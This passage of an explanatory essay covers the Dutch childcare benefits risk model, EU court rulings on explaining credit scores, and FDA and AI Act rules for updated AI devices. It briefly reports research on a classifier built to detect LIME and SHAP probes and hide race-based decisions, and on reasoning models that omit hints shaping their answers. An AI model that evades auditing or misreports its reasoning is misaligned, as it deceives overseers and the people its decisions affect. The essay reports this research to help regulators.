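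But when the department retrained the model in 2018, citizenship no longer helped to predict incorrect applications, and the scorecard left it out from October. The tax authority attributed this to better public information and an improved application form, which it said had reduced the number of mistakes. A strong feedback loop should have kept citizenship in the model, so its removal is some evidence against such a loop, at least by that date. The evidence isn't conclusive, because other indicators that correlate with citizenship could have replaced it.

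Retraining removed an unlawful indicator that, as far as the record shows, no official had removed on principle. It did so only because the indicator had stopped being useful, and it could have restored the indicator if it had become useful again.

### The legal findings, the inquiries and the redress

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the department had broken data protection law in three ways. The department had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used citizenship in the risk model, and used nationality when looking for organised fraud. The second and third practices were also discriminatory.

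Nationality matters for childcare benefit because a foreigner qualifies only if she is living in the country lawfully. The regulator accepted that the department needed applicants' nationality to decide who was entitled. But citizenship alone is a poor test of entitlement. A Polish mother registered with a Dutch municipality and a Ghanaian father with a valid permit both met the lawful residence condition, yet the model gave both a higher risk score than a Dutch applicant. The department could have used an indicator that combined nationality with registration or a residence permit, which would have been more accurate and less intrusive. The regulator therefore held that the cruder indicator was unnecessary and that the unequal treatment had no objective justification.

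European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In its ruling, the regulator did not apply this restriction to the risk model because an official reviewed the selected cases, even though the official did not know why they had been selected. Amnesty argues that this review also deprived the parents in those cases of the right to meaningful information about the model's logic.

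The regulator did not find enough evidence that the department aimed to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that it would do so. Amnesty International still considers the practice racial profiling, because such profiling can occur without intent. It cites the use of nationality elsewhere in the department, and officials who called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The government objected that citizenship was not the same as nationality. Amnesty rejected that argument because the model sorted people by whether their nationality was Dutch.

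The investigation took a long time partly because the tax authority gave the regulator wrong answers. In July 2017 it said that it held no data on second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the department's director conceded that this had been partly incorrect and incomplete. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that the tax authority had put his investigators on the wrong track several times, as Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reported. In January 2020 the benefits system still contained second nationalities for 110,000 Dutch citizens, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit, and the clean-up of this data ended that June.

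In November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the three violations. The minister had accepted the findings and said the model should never have used citizenship. In April 2022 the regulator imposed another €3.7 million fine over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Neither fine helped the parents, because one part of the state was paying another.

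Parliament held two inquiries. The first inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), came out in December 2020 and led to the government's resignation a month later. The second looked at Dutch anti-fraud policy more widely. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), blamed the government, parliament and the courts.

Redress has been slow. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received money. Amnesty complained that the scheme paid nothing specifically for discrimination. Applications closed at the end of 2023, but in 2025 the government was still settling parents' claims for their actual losses and did not expect to finish before 2027.

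### How much of the harm came from the model

A high score by itself meant a delayed payment and a request for documents. That can be serious for a family with no savings, but people were usually ruined by what happened afterwards.

If a mother received €12,000 in childcare benefits in a year and mistakenly paid the daycare centre €200 too little of her own contribution, the tax authority would reclaim all €12,000. A sensible rule would reclaim an amount in proportion to the shortfall. Amnesty reports that a missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same effect. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

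If an official had also labelled her a fraudster, the next step followed automatically from simple arithmetic, with no model involved. The tax authority presumed that parents with that label had acted with intent or gross negligence if they had received more than €10,000 a year or had to repay more than €3,000. They then lost the right to repay in instalments. Poor families crossed these thresholds most easily because they received the largest benefits.

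Officials made matters worse by often giving no answer to parents who asked what was wrong with their papers. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. Amnesty International points out that this gave the authority a reason to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

Officials investigated many families whom the model had not selected. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to pursue organised fraud. The team acted on tips from the police, health services and other parts of the tax authority. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, it occasionally looked up risk scores for people it was already investigating, but it did not use the model to choose its cases. In January 2014 a suspicion about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to pull the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Their own analysis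 then found no link between nationality and abuse. The 232 families whose treatment the national ombudsman condemned in 2017 as disproportionately harsh were also part of one of this team's cases.

A rough calculation supports this. If the model sent 100 applications a month to manual review, it selected at most 7,200 families from 2013 to the end of 2018. That is far below the 42,000 parents who had come forward by mid-2021, and many of the reviews must have ended without an accusation. The estimate would be too low if officials reviewed every application that scored above 0.8, and not everyone who came forward turned out to be a victim. The split can't be exact without a count of the families the model selected.

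The model therefore seems to have caused a real but fairly small share of the harm. Amnesty itself calls it "a small but important" aspect of the scandal. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, most of the families the model selected would have faced some delay and perhaps a modest bill. Families would still have lost their homes if a lottery had replaced the model and the actual repayment rule had stayed in place, although foreigners would not have been at higher risk. That higher risk matters a great deal in law and to the people concerned, but it came from a badly chosen indicator that a fixed rule could also have contained.

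### Rotterdam's welfare model

The city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the recipient. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the trained model and data about its training through freedom of information requests and published their results with the magazine *WIRED* in 2023.

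Because they had the model itself, they could enter a made-up person, change one characteristic and see how the score changed. No Dutch parent could do this with the childcare model. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise the score. The city had already stopped using the model in 2021, after its own audit office warned that the results could be biased.

This model had hundreds of decision trees, which made it far more complicated than a scorecard, and nobody could have understood it by reading it. The journalists could test it because the city eventually handed it over and it didn't change during their tests. But keeping the model fixed had not made it fair. It had learned from past investigations, not all of which the city had chosen at random, so the problem with checked files applied here too.

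### Whether to ban self-learning systems

Amnesty International wants governments to ban self-learning algorithms "at the point of deployment" in public decisions that have legal effects, affect people's rights and freedoms, or have a major impact on society. It also wants governments not to use black-box systems in high-risk areas such as detecting benefit fraud. Its main argument is that the rule of law requires citizens to be able to predict and verify what the state does. If an algorithm keeps adjusting itself, eventually no one, including its designers, may understand how it reaches a decision. Amnesty adds that such a system can amplify unintended bias.

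There are good reasons to ban a model from learning during use. A benefits office rarely needs a model that changes from day to day, and retraining every few months would be enough. Under a ban, two parents who apply in the same week would face the same model, and a court could later find out which one it was.

This ban would probably have changed nothing in the Dutch case. If the scorecards stayed fixed between training runs, the model was not learning while in use, and the department could have kept using it. To cover this model, the ban would have to include retraining, which would be a mistake. Agencies would have to keep using models as they became outdated or return to rules written by officials, and in this case officials themselves had searched for Ghanaians. A narrow ban would also fail to prevent feedback loops, since retraining is enough to create them. EU law now requires makers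 of high-risk systems that keep learning to guard against these loops.

The proposal on black boxes is closer to what went wrong, but what it covers depends on the definition of the term. If a black box is a model that no one can read, the proposal would again not cover the scorecard. If it is a system whose workings the agency hides from its own officials and the public, the childcare model is a clear example, and the remedy is disclosure. It is harder to decide whether a benefits office should be allowed to use something like the Rotterdam model, which outsiders can test thoroughly but can't read. A reliabilist might allow it if the tests are good enough, but that seems too lenient for fraud detection, because a person under suspicion needs to know what to disprove.

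Amnesty's lesser-known recommendations would have done more for the parents. It asks for a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or stand-ins for them to score people for possible fraud. It also calls for a public register of the algorithms that agencies use, a compulsory human rights assessment before and during use, and meaningful information for the people affected, even when an official makes the final decision. The government replied in 2021 that it was already improving its policy, and pointed to an assessment framework and a guide to non-discriminatory AI. Amnesty answered that agencies did not have to follow either.

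## Credit scores and the right to an explanation in Europe

The Dutch officials who reviewed applications got no reasons from the model, so they had none to give parents. Credit applicants are often in a similar position. A bank may refuse a loan because of a score that another company calculated, without anyone at the bank knowing how the score was produced. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts such decisions and gives the people affected a right to information about them. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have made that right much more definite. It is less clear whether a lender can comply when its model is a black box or has changed since the decision.

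### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, concerns a woman whom a lender turned down after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

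The central question was whether a probability can be a "decision". The Court interpreted the word broadly, to cover any act that significantly affects a person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. Producing the score is therefore already a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

A narrower reading would have left applicants without a way to get an explanation. The bank formally makes the decision but generally can't explain a score it didn't calculate. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have had no duty to do so, because it would not have counted as making the decision.

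The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. A decision is exempt if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human review, give their own view and contest the result. It was doubtful whether SCHUFA's scoring met any of these exceptions. The only German provision that might have authorised it regulated the use of scores, not their production, and the Court left it to the German court to decide whether that was enough.

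A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out that the result depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave. Suppose bank A refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose score is below its threshold, while staff at bank B read such applicants' payslips and accept 40 of every 100. The score is clearly a decision for bank A's applicants, but it is doubtful whether it is one for bank B's, and the agency may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. The test still seems better than asking whether a person signed the refusal, because companies can't escape it by employing someone to click "confirm".

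### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the CJEU in 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency replied that the logic was a trade secret.

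In 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the agency, which had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already given her enough information, although it had added nothing since the ruling. CK went to court again. According to the Vienna court, the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

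Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in light of its purpose, which is to let people contest decisions effectively. They can't do that without understanding the reasons for a decision, so they have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, in plain language, and clear about which of their data the company used. A company can't withhold it because its model is too complex.

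An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data counted the same. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the agency could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, before the GDPR took effect. The CJEU said only that the Vienna court could find such an explanation sufficient, so companies remain free to explain decisions in other ways.

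CK's main problem was that an explanation she could understand could still be false. The expert had proposed giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU did not require this, but held that the agency must explain how it reached the actual assessment and why that differed from what it had told her. She would still be unable to check this second explanation herself, even though the agency's first one had apparently been wrong.

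### What a refused applicant needs to know

Suppose Ilse applies for a loan of €6,000. The lender adds up points and lends to anyone with at least 60.

| | Ilse's details | Her points | Better band | Points in that band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net monthly income | €2,150 | 18 | €2,400 or more | 26 |
| Missed payments in two years | One | 16 | None | 30 |
| Time at current address | Eight months | 4 | One year or more | 10 |
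| Other loans | None | 16 | Already the best | 16 |
| Total | | 54 | | |

The lender might write, "We assessed your creditworthiness by a recognised statistical method, in which we gave your financial and personal data equal weight." This explanation would not be enough, because Ilse couldn't tell from it what had counted against her.

A lender with a more complicated model might send her the whole calculation:

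$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_{200}x_{200})}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that she will repay, each $x$ is a fact about her and each $\beta$ is its weight. With the 200 weights attached, this would be complete and accurate, and a statistician could use it. Ilse probably couldn't, so it would also fail the Court's test. (The table above is a formula too, but most people could follow it.)

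A sufficient letter might read: "We used your income, payment record, time at your address and other loans. You scored 54 points and needed 60. You lost the most points for a missed payment to a phone company in October. We would have said yes if you had not missed that payment, if your net income had been €2,400 a month, or if you had lived at your address for a full year."

If Ilse paid the October bill on time, she can now send the receipt and ask for a new decision. If the record is right, she knows that waiting four months may be enough.

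The lender still chooses which counterfactuals to mention. If its model also gave points for being a man, the letter could leave out this discrimination even if every sentence in it were true. This is why it is important that the Court requires that people can understand which data the company used. Some Dutch parents would have learned what was wrong with the childcare model from one sentence beginning "If you had been a Dutch citizen".

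### Trade secrets

Credit agencies object that explanations reveal their methods to competitors and help applicants manipulate their scores. The CJEU accepts that trade secrets deserve protection, but it does not let the company decide how much. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides what the applicant may see. The company may not withhold all information from the applicant. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret.

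This seems a sensible compromise, and it partly solves CK's problem, because an authority that has the formula can check whether the explanation is true. Counterfactuals also reduce the conflict. Ilse's letter reveals three thresholds that matter to her, and a competitor would need many such letters to reconstruct a complicated model.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a different approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker treated the weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he couldn't challenge the score's scientific validity. The court upheld the sentence, noting that he could check his answers and the public records used in the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.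 It ruled that a score must not determine a sentence, and that future reports must include warnings that the method is secret and that some studies had raised concerns about how it treats minority offenders. Such warnings may make judges more cautious, but they don't give defendants anything specific to rebut. The European approach at least lets someone independent examine the trade secret.

### Explaining a model that has changed since

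Suppose the lender refuses Ilse on 3 March and she asks for an explanation on 20 May. In April the lender retrained its model, which now requires an income of €2,700 and ignores how long applicants have lived at their address. An explanation based on the retrained model would not tell her why she was refused, because the lender used the earlier model in March.

Neither judgment discusses model versions, but the words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation should cover the March model. So does the ruling that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the assessment it actually made of CK. Ilse may also need to know about the May model. If she gets a raise to €2,400 and reapplies because of the letter, the lender will refuse her again. A careful lender would date its counterfactuals and warn her that the model has changed, although neither judgment clearly requires this.

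To explain the March decision, the lender needs the exact data the model received, including anything a credit agency supplied, and the model as it stood that day. It also needs the code that prepared the data, the threshold, and any rules it applied after the score. A version number in Ilse's file does not help if the lender has overwritten that version.

With a retrained system, this means keeping one copy of each release. A self-learning system may change every night, but limited storage is rarely a good reason not to keep every version. Daily copies of a 50-megabyte scoring model would take up about 18 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If the model changes after every application, the lender can save it each night, log the day's updates in order, and replay them up to the moment Ilse applied. This works only if the log also records any random choices made during the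 updates.

The log may raise a privacy problem, because it can contain other applicants' data and the GDPR forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than necessary. The lender could avoid this by calculating Ilse's counterfactuals on 3 March and storing only the results. Those results would be enough to write her a letter but not to settle a dispute about its accuracy, because no one could check the letter against a model that no longer exists.

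Even the Vienna expert's check would fail with a self-learning system, because it requires a year of scores calculated by one rule, and a model that changes every night might not use the same rule two days running. A lender that can't restore the version it used for a decision can't show what rule it applied. Failing to keep records presumably doesn't excuse a company from explaining itself, since complexity doesn't, so such a lender probably shouldn't use a self-learning model for decisions under Article 22.

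### Explanations that sound right but aren't

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. The Court's standard requires a faithful explanation, but a reader like Ilse can judge only whether it is plausible.

For a scorecard, a faithful explanation takes simple arithmetic. For black boxes, many developers use LIME or a related tool, SHAP, which calculates how much of a result to attribute to each input. A simple version of SHAP starts from a comparison applicant, changes her details to Ilse's one at a time, and averages the effect of each change over every possible order.

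Suppose Ilse tries another lender, whose black box in effect approves people only if they earn at least €2,400 *and* have missed no payments. She fails both conditions, and the comparison applicant meets both. Write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If the tool changes the income first, the result falls from 1 to 0. If it changes the income second, the result is already 0 and stays there. The income's share is therefore

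$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-1)+(0-0)\big]=-\tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the missed payment gets the same share. Told that each factor accounted for half of the refusal, Ilse might send in her receipt and expect a yes. But the lender would refuse her again because of her income. The tool's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't answer the question she has to answer in order to contest the decision.

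Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this weakness is general. They prove that for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would behave if the inputs changed. They also found that running the model repeatedly with different inputs can work better when the question is well defined.

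A dishonest developer can also exploit these tools. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial variations of a person's data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that could usually recognise these artificial cases. It classified real defendants by race alone but used a harmless rule whenever it detected a probe. As a result, the tools often showed the harmless inputs as the most important. Few lenders are likely to do this, but a regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination can't rely on a SHAP chart to rule it out.

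Lenders may also be tempted to have a language model write the letter. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave language models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These are older models and the task wasn't lending, but the result is a good reason to check a language model's explanation of a decision against the scoring model before accepting it.

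Counterfactuals do better here, provided that the lender gets them by running the real model. If the saved March model approves Ilse's application when only her income is changed, to €2,400, then that sentence in her letter is true, however opaque the model is. Durán and Jongsma's complaint that an explanation tool is just one more algorithm has much less force against this method. But the method establishes only a few facts about the model and can't show that the model is fair. To assess fairness, an authority would have to test many pairs of applicants who differ in one respect, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model.

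### Enforcement and changes to the law

Authorities have started to punish companies that don't explain automated refusals. In 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company about €492,000. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit, and had not given them adequate reasons when they asked. Disputes about scores from an outside agency are harder to resolve, because under the SCHUFA judgment a national court must establish how strongly the lender relied on the score.

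The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, adds a separate right in Article 86. If an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so bank B's applicants would be covered even if its staff read every payslip. But the bank must give the explanation, and it may again not know how the agency calculated the score. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

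It is unclear when applicants can use Article 86. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as essential services until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for these systems, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that no credit model counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect.

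Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It would present automated decisions as permitted under certain conditions instead of prohibited with exceptions. It would also clarify that automating a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is abandoning a general ban, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticises the same shift. The change to the contract exception probably matters more than the more permissive wording, because Ilse's lender could much more easily justify having no human in the process, although she could still contest the refusal.

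Member state governments may not want this change. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a Council compromise text that emerged in March appeared to drop the amendment to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists many changes to the GDPR in that position but none to Article 22. This is consistent with the March draft but doesn't prove that the Council's position leaves out the amendment.

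The Council's text would also affect access requests. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a company could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate an abusive intention, for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A refused customer who asks once is unlikely to be affected, but someone like CK, who had to press for an answer for years, might have to show that she was acting in good faith. In late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), negotiations still depended on the European Parliament adopting its own position. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 and both judgments continue to apply unchanged.

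## Medical devices and other products that change after approval

A medical device regulator has to decide about versions of a device that don't exist yet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device on evidence about one version, and that evidence may not hold for the next. Makers therefore generally need a new authorisation for important changes, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This rule suits an artificial hip whose design changes once in ten years, but an AI developer who wants to retrain every few months would have to keep applying or leave a worse model in hospitals.

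The FDA proposed a solution in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, describing the changes it may make later and how it must test each one. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without asking again. In effect the FDA approves a procedure for making new versions, and a doctor's reason to trust next year's model is that the procedure tends to produce good ones. EU law has a similar rule, and a new directive makes manufacturers liable for some of what their products learn after sale.

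### What a change control plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the agency kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. Such a plan could cover, for example, a tool that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays.

The first part, the **description of modifications**, lists the planned changes, which might include retraining the model on X-rays from more hospitals and accepting images from a new brand of scanner. "Improve the algorithm" would be too vague, because nobody could test whether a change fell within it. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so tumour detection could not be one of them. The maker has to state how often it expects to update the tool, whether a person or the software will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the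 same version.

In the second part, the **modification protocol**, the maker explains how it will collect new X-rays and keep the test images away from the people training the model. It states what will trigger retraining, such as a certain number of new images or a visible shift in the incoming ones. It also sets the tests and pass marks in advance and describes how it will inform users and monitor the tool after an update. If a new version fails, the maker must record the failure and not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

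The FDA wants makers to test each new version against both the previous one and the original. This prevents a slow decline. If a maker compared each version only with the one before it and tolerated a loss of three percentage points each time, performance could fall by fifteen points over five updates without any version failing its test.

The third part, the **impact assessment**, covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. For example, retraining might make the tool more accurate on hospital scanners but less accurate on the portable scanners that the other change allows.

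The guidance isn't binding, but if a maker departs from an authorised plan, the FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could ask for its seizure or an injunction.

A plan can in principle cover a self-learning device. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, including updates that differ between hospitals, and suggests that makers limit how far the software may change itself. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". The maker would have to automate the plan's tests so that they run before each update takes effect, and someone would have to supply the correct answers those tests need.

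### One device's first update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyzes chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider this result with other evidence before deciding whether to order invasive tests such as a biopsy.

The FDA authorised the device in 2024 but set out its reservations in *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*. Imvaria had tested the device on 300 patients. Among the 137 whose scans had slices thin enough for the intended use, it flagged 55% of those with IPF (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 82% of the others (its specificity). A panel of five experts who couldn't see the biopsy results had a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 95%. The FDA disagreed with Imvaria's targets, which compared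 the device's sensitivity with that of the very cautious experts but its specificity with a fixed, easier figure of 80%. It also worried that the scans, which dated from 2005 to 2018, might not represent modern equipment. It concluded that the device offered "a small probable benefit" and ordered a further study with modern scans after release.

The FDA authorised the change control plan later, on 7 November 2025, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. The FDA's summary, as republished by Innolitics, lists three permitted changes: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and lung function, as long as the device still uses the scan. Each new version must perform no worse than the one before, by the statistical standards of the original test.

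Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Imvaria, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. They write that the plan was part of the original authorisation, which doesn't match the FDA's record. They added a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan, and combined its output with that of the first. If any of those details are missing, the device uses version 1. They then ran both versions on the same 300 patients as before.

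| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients flagged, all scans | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Other patients correctly not flagged, all scans | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |
| IPF patients flagged, thin slices only | 22 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Other patients correctly not flagged, thin slices only | 80 of 97 | 82 of 97 |

The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. Since version 2 got six more right overall, it must have been right on eight of the ten and version 1 on two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck.

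However, version 2 could pass without improving, as long as the data ruled out a loss of ten percentage points or more. It passed comfortably, with an estimated gain in sensitivity of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1). Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also tested version 2 against fixed minimums of 80% for specificity and 30% for sensitivity. A much worse model could have met the sensitivity minimum, so the real protection is the comparison with earlier versions.

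A bigger problem is that Imvaria tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1. Grote and colleagues warned that a test set loses value when developers reuse it. The danger here is limited, because Imvaria trained the new model on other patients, but it will grow with every version tested on these 300. The scans were also no newer than before, so the test supports the claim that version 2 is about as good as version 1 only for scans from 2005 to 2018. Only the study after release could resolve the FDA's doubt about modern scanners.

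### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used this option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The final guidance appeared only in December 2024, so the figure may understate current interest. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers.

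The count doesn't separate updates that a person releases from those that software installs by itself, so it doesn't show whether any authorised device learns during use. About a tenth of the plans didn't report a list of permitted changes. The FDA still described automatic updates as "an evolving area" in December 2024, so self-learning devices are probably very rare, if any exist. Fibresolve is a retrained system rather than a self-learning one.

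Doctors also have to notice that a device has changed. Among the plans that explained how users would hear of an update, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% used a message in the software. A radiologist who has learned over two years when to trust version 1 may not reread the instructions before she uses version 2.

### When the model stays the same and gets worse

A change control plan governs changes to the model, but even a locked model can get worse as patients, equipment or medical practice change. This is called drift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis warning model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms.

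An ordinary technical choice might have a similar effect. In the FDA's figures for Fibresolve, the device wrongly flagged 7% of patients without IPF on scans with slices between 1.5 and 3 millimetres thick, and 32% on thinner slices. These groups were small, and the gap may partly be chance. But if it is real, a hospital that switched to thinner slices for sharper images would get several times as many false alarms from the same software.

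The mix of patients matters too. About 29% of the patients in the thin-slice test had IPF, and 56% of the device's positive results were right. If a clinic used it where only 10% of patients had IPF, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the share of correct positives would be

$$\frac{0.55\times0.10}{0.55\times0.10+0.175\times0.90}\approx 26\%.$$

Even the correct answer can change. In 2022, specialists revised their guidelines to accept a wider range of scan patterns for diagnosing IPF without a biopsy, so a label from 2010 may not match the one a specialist would give today.

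Hospitals can't easily detect drift from their own results. Half of the patients in the Fibresolve study waited 213 days or more between their first assessment and a final diagnosis, so a device might be failing for seven months before a hospital finds out. The hospital would also need many patients to measure the device's accuracy. With 40 confirmed cases of IPF, the study's confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 40% to 69%. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 380 cases, which a single hospital may not see even over many years. The share of patients the device flags as positive is easier to monitor. It flagged 28% of the thin-slice patients in the test, so a rate of 45% at a hospital would mean that something has changed, though the hospital would still have to find out whether the device is wrong.

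Manufacturers are better placed than individual hospitals to monitor a device's performance because they can combine data from many hospitals. The FDA expects them to monitor safety and performance as they carry out a plan for changing a device, and *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices covers monitoring for drift. But most devices have no such plan, and draft guidance is not binding. In *AI as health care*, the law firm Hogan Lovells says that new FDA frameworks for evaluating real-world performance are still to come. Reports of harmful events are a poor substitute for monitoring because when a tool and a doctor both miss a disease, nobody may realise that the tool has failed.

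### Systems that keep learning under the AI Act

EU law addresses systems that keep learning after sale more explicitly. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after any substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the maker didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

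This resembles the FDA's approach but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a maker must describe the changes, and that its concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules. A maker could write "the alarm threshold will adapt to local practice" and claim that this covers almost anything. Assessors should refuse that description because no one could test the range of devices it allows.

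Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and security. It requires makers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. Read strictly, this duty applies only to systems that continue to learn after release, so it might not cover a fixed model that a benefits agency retrains once a year on its own past checks.

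Under Article 14, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected performance, guard against automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. For a system that keeps learning, this presumably includes knowing what it has learned, because its limits may have changed since delivery.

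Most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk because an independent body has to certify it under the medical device rules. These duties won't apply to it until 2 August 2028, eight months later than for credit scoring, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so none of these articles cover a weapon that learns.

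### Liability for what a product learns

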